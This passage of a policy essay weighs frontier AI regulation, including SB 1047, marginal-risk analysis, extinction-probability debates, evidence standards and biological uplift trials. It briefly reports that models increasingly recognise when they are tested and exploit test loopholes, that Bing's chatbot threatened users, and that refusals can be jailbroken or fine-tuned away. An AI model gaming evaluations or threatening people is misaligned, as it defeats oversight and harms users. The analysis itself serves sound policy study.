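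Suppose the published model is harmless, but a third party retrains it on private laboratory data until it can help make a pathogen. The developer tested the model honestly and found nothing. Holding the developer responsible would be unfair. It would also be useless, because the only available precaution was never to publish anything. SB 1047 handled this case awkwardly. In June 2024 Wiener proposed to release the original developer from liability if somebody fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of its original training compute. Howard replied that the retrained Qwen 2 had needed far less, so the original developer would still have been liable for behaviour somebody else had added. The final bill instead used a $10 million spending threshold, which a small developer retraining the model could also stay under.

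Howard's proposal works better in this case. His rule for deployed systems would count the compute of every model that goes into one, including all merges and fine-tunes. The duties would then fall on the retrainer who deployed the dangerous version and who knows what data went in. But when a tiny amount of fine-tuning changes what a model does, as in Howard's example, the original may have had the ability all along, hidden only by a trained refusal. A fair rule would have to distinguish retraining that adds a capability from retraining that uncovers one. A regulator could usually get a good idea of which had happened by testing the original without its refusals.

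The remaining case is a model that its developer never releases and uses only inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments. An incident in July 2026 involved an internal model. Ng's approach gives a regulator little to inspect in this case, because there is no customer and no application on the market. A model-level rule that requires tests only before release would miss it too. Howard wrote in 2024 that deployment can be internal or external, and that there is no safety reason to treat them differently. If a developer connects a half-trained model to outside systems to evaluate it, he counts that as deployment.

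Howard's rule would therefore cover the internal model, but somebody would have to know that the model exists. In practice, this means the state has to require the developer to report on it, as SB 53 does for large developers. It hardly matters whether this is called a use-level or a model-level rule, since it binds the same company at the same time. Howard has a particular reason to want such a rule, because his main fear in 2023 was that people inside a few companies would have full access to powerful models while everybody else got a restricted service. He thought this gap would give those companies enormous power. He preferred to open the models up, but a reporting duty would at least let outsiders see how wide the gap is.

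### Resilience as the neglected defence

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in 2024 that most defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the places where attacks do their damage. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this idea with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour "a broad portfolio of defenses", with model alignment as only one part. They call resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part and want it to become central.

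They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, rather than a separate and possibly superintelligent species. Their case for resilience rests mainly on a forecast that highly capable models will remain widely available. If that forecast is right, a society can't rely indefinitely on keeping such models away from criminals.

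Resilience no longer lacks attention. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. But when the foundation first announced a commitment of that size, in October 2025, the money was also meant for medical research, and a commitment doesn't mean that any equipment has been replaced. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. So the claim that resilience is neglected holds up fairly well for actual protection, though not for publicity.

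Resilience and model-level rules mostly complement each other. Defenders need to know what to prepare for, and tests of the newest models are one of the few ways to find out before attackers do. Defences outside the model limit the damage when a developer's tests miss something, or when the model comes from a country without model-level rules.

The two approaches do conflict over open weights. Someone who thinks resilience depends on defenders having the best tools will want capable models made public, while a strict pre-release rule would keep some of them private. The two approaches can also compete for money and political attention, and a government that expects every restriction to fail may not write one. But Kapoor and colleagues want to reduce risk "beyond" alignment and non-proliferation, which leaves room for both.

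The balance between regulating models and regulating their uses should depend on how fast society can adapt to each threat. A mail provider can update a phishing filter overnight, but a country may need years to build up vaccine production or replace the control systems in its water plants. Howard wrote in 2023 that "we have time", and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Progress since then makes that forecast a poor basis for planning, so the case for regulating models to gain time for slower defences is stronger than it was when he wrote.

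Somebody also has to pay for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society. Developers profit from the good uses of their models, so morally they should bear some of the cost of the bad ones, but Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no legal tool to make them do so. A levy on frontier developers or an insurance requirement could be such a tool. Either would apply to developers however people later used their models, and a levy could pay for defences against attackers using anybody's model.

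## What it means to call a risk speculative

A duty or levy on developers is easier to justify if the danger behind it is real. Critics of frontier AI laws often call the danger speculative, which can mean at least four things:

- **Never observed:** the harm hasn't happened yet.
- **No known mechanism:** nobody has explained convincingly how it would happen.
- **No reliable probability:** nobody can say how likely it is.
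- **No proof of added risk:** nobody has shown that AI makes the harm likelier or worse than existing tools do.

A risk can be speculative in one of these senses and not in the others. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but the mechanism is clear and scientists can estimate the probability. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out how the gases in spray cans could destroy ozone. The United States banned most sprays containing them in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Fake sexual images of real people, by contrast, were common long before generative AI, so the open question was how much AI would add.

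Representative Lofgren's complaint about SB 1047 was mainly that nobody had observed the harm. When Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of human extinction speculative, they mean that nobody has a reliable probability for it. The complaint that nobody has explained how the harm would happen is usually about AI systems escaping human control. This complaint is weaker for cyberattacks, because it is easy to describe how a model could help with one. It could find a flaw in some software and write code that exploits it.

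Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has made every complaint except the one about probability. He came closest to the one about mechanism in a 2024 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*. He said that language models basically average over the text they learn from, and that he saw no sign that they would be good at anything new. If that were right, it would be hard to see how a model could become much more dangerous than other software. But later results count against this claim. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. Models have gone well beyond that since.

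### Casado's case for waiting

Less than three months after the veto of SB 1047, Casado (2024) argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand what AI adds to the risks of ordinary computer systems. He wrote that decades of policy on computer systems already apply to AI, while the discussion of added risks was "still very much based on research questions and hypotheticals". He listed "attempting to regulate math" and backdoors in encryption among the policies that had failed every time. But he thought export limits on chips had probably done some good, so he didn't object to every control on the technology itself.

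Casado gave two examples of fears that had not come true. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and it released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Casado pointed out that companies had since run far more powerful models for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape". His other example was the prediction that deepfakes would skew the 2024 American presidential election. He said there had not been "a single meaningful example". Somebody did use phone calls with a fake of Joe Biden's voice that January to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in their primary, but nobody has shown that the calls changed the result.

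In the podcast, Casado also compared AI with the early internet. The Morris worm, a program that copied itself between machines in 1988, had shown that an attack could take down important computers. The United States had also become more vulnerable than its rivals because it relied more on networks. Even so, he said, after years of debate the country chose to regulate applications and not the underlying computer science. With AI, he said, people were worrying about "theoretical threats on bioweapons that don't even exist yet".

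The comparison with the internet is a useful reminder that governments have lived with unpredictable technology before. But it supports his conclusion only if the decision about the internet was a good one, and he called that a different discussion. The open internet brought enormous growth, but it also left hospitals exposed to criminals who lock their records and demand a ransom. Someone who thinks earlier security rules would have been worth having could use the same history to argue for acting sooner on AI.

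### What the absence of disasters shows

Casado treats the lack of disasters as evidence of safety. It is evidence, but its strength depends on how likely a real danger was to have caused a disaster by now.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular danger is real. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the danger exists in 300. If a real danger had a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster by now, then 30 of those 300 worlds have already had one. A person who has seen no disaster must be in one of the other 270 dangerous worlds or the 700 safe ones, so their estimate should fall to 270 / 970, or about 28%.

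If a real danger would have shown itself with probability 90%, only 30 dangerous worlds are still silent, and the belief should fall to 30 / 730, or about 4%. In general, with a starting belief *p* and a probability *d* that a real danger would have shown itself, the new belief is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

So people who cite the lack of disasters have to argue that *d* is high. They need to show that capable models have been available for long enough to people who want to do harm, and that others would have noticed the results. People who remain worried have to explain why *d* is low. Perhaps models gained the relevant ability only recently, few people want to use it, or an attack takes years to prepare. They should also say what would raise *d*, because otherwise no period without a disaster, however long, could count as evidence against their view.

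By this test, Casado's examples are good evidence about the dangers they concern. In 2024 the tools for making deepfakes were cheap, many people had a motive to use them, and thousands of journalists were looking for cases. A deepfake capable of swinging an election would probably have come to light, so *d* was high. It was also high for GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download for five years when Casado wrote.

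Neither example is much evidence about biological weapons. Few people want to start a pandemic, and those who do would need laboratory work as well as advice. According to Bengio and colleagues, it was only in 2025 that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. We would therefore expect a few years without an AI-assisted pandemic whether or not the danger is real.

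Each year without visible harm is some evidence that a danger isn't real. If a real danger had a 10% chance of showing itself each year, someone who initially thought it 30% likely that the danger was real would lower that to about 20% after five quiet years and 13% after ten. But this assumes that the danger stays the same, and earlier quiet years are weaker evidence about a much more capable model. The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line drawn through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current technology and not the future systems that people fear.

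The calculation also gives no basis for the initial 30%. Someone who starts at 1% would end at 0.9% or 0.1%. And the calculation assumes that nothing has happened, which is disputed for cyberattacks. Smaller incidents and near misses are also evidence, even if no disaster follows.

### Failed warnings and failed reassurances

Casado's examples of failed warnings are fair, but reassurances fail too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. The paper says these successes helped lull engineers into neglecting warnings, but it was mostly managers who neglected them. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had advised against launching in the cold because they were worried about rubber seals, which hot gas had already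 damaged on several earlier flights. The record of nine successes therefore contained evidence of the danger, and people had grown used to it.

Casper and colleagues also quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 called the science too uncertain for drastic action on the climate. They set these beside a line from Lofgren's side of the SB 1047 debate and invite readers to guess who said what. The striking resemblance proves less than it seems to, because the US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The doctor was resisting existing evidence, while Lofgren was pointing out that the evidence did not exist yet. The tobacco case is a good reason to ask who benefits from a call for more research, but such a call can be right.

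Some reassurances about AI have also failed, including Howard's "we have time" and Casado's doubt that models would be much good at new things. Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk that open models add in finding software flaws as low. That rating is also out of date, but it was a better kind of reassurance than Casado's because they named the conditions it depended on, including that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Readers could therefore tell when it no longer applied.

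Some warnings are hard to judge because people acted on them. The ozone layer is recovering only because governments phased out the gases that Molina and Rowland had warned about. GPT-2 is easier to judge because the feared widespread misuse did not occur even after OpenAI released the full model.

Nobody has a complete list of warnings and reassurances about new technologies, so each side can choose the cases it likes. Those cases don't show what share of warnings come true, but they do show that false alarms and false reassurances can differ greatly in the harm they do. The false alarm about GPT-2 delayed one model by nine months, while the false reassurance about *Challenger* led to seven deaths. A false alarm that led to a bad law could do far more harm than a nine-month delay.

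### Marginal risk, step by step

Casado says regulators should focus on marginal risk, an idea he credits to leading AI academics, but he defines it differently than they do. He means a new class of risk that needs a "paradigmatic shift in policy". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the amount by which open models increase the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology. If AI made an old kind of fraud ten times as common, the marginal risk would be large under the paper's definition and zero under his. Regulators should use the paper's definition, because an old kind of crime harms its victims as much as a new one.

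Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from the methods of computer security to set out six steps for judging marginal risk. They tried them on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target public figures and people they know |
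| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools existed; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images |
| Describe existing defences | Defenders use the same tools, pay for bug reports and layer their protections | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Look for evidence of added risk | The researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model | Open models can depict a specific person, take little skill to use and had already harmed people |
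| Ask how easily defences could adapt | Models can help defenders find flaws too | Nobody can recall released models, though a crackdown on specially tailored ones is feasible |
| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Result in early 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

They then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had not completed every step. The comparison with existing tools was often missing. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, called an MIT study of biological risk a cautionary tale because it lacked this comparison. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

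Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't show on its own that open models add risk. But Casado concluded that AI "appears to be tremendously safe" because nobody had measured the added risk properly. An unmeasured risk might be small or large, and if he applied his own rule consistently, he could not call it small.

Demands for proof of marginal risk can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose each new model raises the chance of a successful attack by only 5% compared with the models already available. Every release looks acceptable on its own, but after fifteen of them the chance has doubled. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up in this way. A regulator could detect the buildup by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2022. The six steps allow for this,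 since Kapoor and colleagues say analysts can use more than one baseline.

They also acknowledge that the method can't weigh a model's risks against its benefits, so it doesn't settle whether to release the model, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm a model could do later, because people can fine-tune it or find new jailbreaks. It also reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. So nearly three years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for this evidence, critics can still say that it is missing, though they can't fairly claim that researchers looked everywhere and found nothing.

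### Probabilities of extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability is not a justification unless somebody can explain where it came from.

A car insurer can justify its risk estimates by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened, and the extinction of other animals is weak evidence about whether people will lose control of superintelligent machines. For asteroids, scientists can count small impacts and use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, and in a 2022 forecasting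 tournament a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate among skilled forecasters.

A forecaster's track record can't settle who is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event and reports it. Another also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. The two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and even then their scores differ very little. Being confident of telling who was better would take around a hundred million forecasts with a common scoring rule, and around a trillion with another. A forecaster could therefore enormously exaggerate the probability of rare disasters for a whole career without the scores showing it.

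This matters because small probabilities of huge losses can justify almost anything. A 1% chance of billions of deaths might justify halting AI development, while a far smaller chance might not, and nobody can reliably distinguish the two probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development that rest on such estimates. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

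Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat a precise probability of extinction as a measurement. But they also say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. A reader commented under the AI as Normal Technology essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that good policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not a finding about AI.

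Their argument also applies less widely than people sometimes claim. The harms covered by SB 1047 included cyberattacks that cause $500 million of damage, and attacks on that scale have happened. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Forecasters can use such attacks as precedents, though they must still guess how much AI changes the odds. The argument is strongest against a policy that makes sense only if extinction is fairly likely, such as a worldwide halt.

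### The call for a high evidentiary standard

On 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen academics, including Li, Stoica and Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Otherwise, they warned, a major law might do more harm than good. *Transformer* reported a sudden rise in such calls at the time, and took them to imply that SB 1047 was not based on evidence.

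The statement is more balanced than that. Its signatories expected "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" in the near future and wanted an early warning system as soon as possible, with laboratory tests and reports of real misuse. They suggested that a registry of capable models might help, and proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a model gaining a certain ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a condition will occur could still agree on what to do if it did.

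But they never said what makes a policy "highly committal" or how much evidence would be enough. The answer matters for SB 1047, which mixed light duties with heavy ones. Requiring developers to publish a safety protocol commits a state to very little, while banning the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk commits it to much more. Someone could fully accept the standard and still support the bill's lighter duties.

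Casper and colleagues build their reply on this difference. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how developers do it and what they must record, such as a requirement for nutrition labels. They say limited evidence can be a reason to delay the first kind of rule, but is a reason to adopt the second kind quickly, because it produces evidence. They list fifteen measures of the second kind, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

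They also doubt that governments will get neutral evidence by waiting, because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong, though other developers might have learned from one. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler prejudice remains in the words it associates with that group. Lawyers also advise companies not to describe dangers in documents that a court might later read. A developer may therefore avoid creating the evidence critics want unless the law requires it.

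Much of the research also comes from companies that the rules would affect. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen signatories, including Li, who co-founded World Labs, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the statement didn't disclose. The signatories later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't name the companies, as they should have from the start. The omission doesn't refute their argument, and supporters of regulation have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a bias in the other direction, because people who think AI could change or end the world are more likely to go into AI research or to forecast its dangers.

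Casper and colleagues take the cost of their measures a little too lightly. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which may be true of registration alone, but fifteen duties together, with outside assessors and the prospect of lawyers comparing a firm's records with its competitors', would be a serious expense for a small company. Their main point still holds, because nobody can consistently demand evidence and oppose every rule that would produce it. All seventeen signatories seem to agree. In July 2025, they and three other experts recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. California's expert working group reached similar conclusions that year.

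### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues, advised by a panel that included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, avoid taking sides on particular laws. They say the evidence dilemma arises because AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks is slow to appear. They warn that a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work.

The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues say there is now robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's effect on software security. A government that wants to act on fake sexual images therefore faces little dilemma. For dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers still rely mostly on laboratory studies, models and theory. Bengio and colleagues say current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control but are improving in relevant areas,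 so conclusive evidence may come only once the danger is present.

Waiting may not by itself produce the better evidence that people who favor delay usually expect. Developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests to themselves, and few outsiders can afford to repeat experiments that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This is why disclosure rules attract support from people who disagree about much else. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, called on policymakers to seek more "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers.

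But a law can only make developers disclose what they know. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. A developer might honestly publish every result it has and still mislead the government about what its model can do.

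## Dangerous capability tests and the evidence from biology

Most of what developers disclose about severe risks comes from dangerous capability tests, which measure what harmful things a model can do or help a person do. Many of these tests concern biological weapons. By July 2025, every frontier developer with a published safety framework had mentioned biological risk in it, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic says biology gets this attention because a virus can spread far beyond an attacker's first target, and because cheaper materials and equipment have removed some of the obstacles that used to protect the public.

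### How researchers test for a dangerous capability

The easiest test to run is a set of questions. Researchers put the same questions to a model and to human experts and compare the scores. They can repeat the test on every new model, but it measures what the model knows, not what a person could do with its help. Some newer tests are more demanding. *ABC-Bench* (2026), for example, gives AI agents multi-step tasks that require both biology and programming.

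In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how much difference that help would make. A good red-teamer may notice a danger that nobody thought to write a test question about. But the result is a personal judgement, and outsiders usually can't check it. For example, Anthropic had one biosecurity expert talk to Claude Opus 4 over two days to find out whether the model would help experts develop new kinds of weapon.

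A randomized trial measures uplift more directly. Researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, then give both groups the same task. If the graders don't know who had the model, the difference between the groups' results is a fair estimate of what the model added, at least for those people and that task. These trials are slow and expensive, and they need many participants if few people can finish the task.

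Testers often switch off a model's safeguards before testing it, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer, and because people may later find a jailbreak, steal the weights or fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model. Scoring refusals differently can also change a result considerably. *ABC-Bench* leaves refused attempts out of its results, while another study from 2026 counted them as zero on one of its tests. Results without safeguards are the right ones for judging an open-weight release, but they overstate the danger of a model that stays on the developer's servers, unless its safeguards are easy to get around.

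### From a capable model to a catastrophe

A model can contribute to a biological attack only if somebody gets its help, wants to cause mass harm, acquires the necessary skill, obtains materials and a place to work, and then succeeds. Sceptics have a reasonable objection at every link of this chain:

- **Access:** Hosted models refuse dangerous requests, and developers can watch for suspicious accounts. This does not apply to open-weight models.
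- **Intent:** Very few people want to start an epidemic. In September 2026 Anthropic reported blocking scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five cases. But research that could support a weapon doesn't prove that anyone wanted one.
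- **Skill:** Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot may not be able to teach it.
- **Materials:** Virologists say that well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. On the other hand, many people already work in one.
- **Success:** The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, and its biological attacks still failed.

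These objections lower estimates of the absolute risk, but most of them don't show that a model adds nothing to it. Suppose that 1 in 100 would-be attackers could learn the skills, 1 in 10 of those could get the materials, and 1 in 10 of those would succeed. Each attacker's chance is then 1 in 10,000. If a model doubles the share who learn the skills, the chance rises to 1 in 5,000. If only 1 in 100 of the skilled attackers could get the materials, both figures would fall by a factor of ten, but the model would still double the risk. The increase would disappear only if the additional people the model helped all failed at a later step. That is possible, since someone who needs a chatbot for the basics may struggle with everything else too.

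Nearly all of the published studies examine skill. They can therefore show that one link has weakened, but not how likely an attack is.

### Two null results from early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial for the research institute RAND in which 15 groups of three people were asked to plan a biological attack. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale. According to the training company AI CERTs, the groups without a model scored 0.22 points higher overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk of an attack.

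A few days later, OpenAI published a larger study of GPT-4, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half had a version that did not refuse requests. Graders marked the written answers out of ten. Accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) calls this "at most a mild uplift" and says it was too small to be conclusive.

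Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that policymakers should not treat either study as definitive. With only 15 groups, RAND could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its volunteers used the public versions of the models, which refused some requests. Both studies graded written work, so neither could show whether a model would help anyone in a laboratory.

Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot that year with eight people and basic tasks, and found no uplift either. But the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than many had thought. When Casado dismissed "theoretical threats on bioweapons" in 2024, the published trials mostly supported him, though they were too small to rule out much.

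### Expert-level scores in 2025

The evidence changed in April 2025, when SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, published the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions describe problems that arise in virology laboratories, often with an image, and ask which of several statements are true. To score, a person or model has to select every true statement and no false ones. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of them.

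That result shows impressive knowledge, but it is limited evidence of danger. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out, and does not measure whether anyone could carry out an attack from start to finish. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, which is not how virologists usually solve problems.

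The test also quickly stopped being useful to Anthropic for ruling out danger, because by May 2025 even one of its older models had exceeded the expert score. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) write that a low score on a test like this is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is hard to interpret because it may not carry over to real work.

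### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. To test whether its models could do this, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). *Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of the company's published results, reports an average score of 25% for the internet-only group and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. The second score was 2.53 times the first. Anthropic had treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable, but it considered 2.53 too close to that limit to be safe. The ratio for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70.

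Other results were less alarming. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Its predecessor did so on 18, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was 27. Every model Anthropic tried scored clearly below the level of concern on four of six computational biology tasks. Red-teamers thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but according to The Stack, Anthropic also found that both of its new models made serious mistakes, which would have caused many attackers to fail.

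Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards anyway. These included better protection of the weights against theft and filters that block a narrow range of biological information. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards, but could no longer rule out that it did.

Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. In July OpenAI gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer. It too called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that much help.

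These ratings mean that the companies could no longer show that their models were safe in this respect. People who cite them as proof that AI can help amateurs make weapons are therefore overstating them. Ho and Berg similarly found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified because the tests could not rule it out. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) went further and argued that existing models could already guide a motivated user. Its examples concern the guidance a model can give, and whether a novice could follow it remained untested.

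### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions, on tasks that modelled parts of the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

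The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed three core tasks. They had planned the trial assuming that the models would roughly double that share, and outside experts and skilled forecasters had also predicted a large effect.

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, outside forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
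| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with models and five without them finished the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The difference in growing cells just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

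This null result is fairly good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers calculated that, with so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely, and the trial had a 5% chance of a false positive. A non-significant result should lower their belief in the doubling from 50% to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. For a tripling, the same calculation gives about 22%.

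Other measures leaned towards a small benefit. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks put the improvement on a typical task at 1.42 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect and even some harm, and the researchers added the pooled analysis after the trial because the main one had so little statistical power. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect but some modest help.

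Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with access to AI models came to think the models helped them less, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing out.

A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten people and a different laboratory task, also found no significant difference. Los Alamos had planned its laboratory work with OpenAI because the earlier studies had looked only at written tasks.

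### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

Almost at the same time, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported a large uplift from models of about the same age. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests, all done on paper or on a computer. The headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still more than a threefold increase. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%.

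The study found no benefit on one of the eight tests, a long virology task in which the internet-only group scored 58% and the group with models 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed the models' advantage. If so, part of the benefit on the other tests came from the models helping people find the right information. But the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for the virology task, so its result is hard to interpret.

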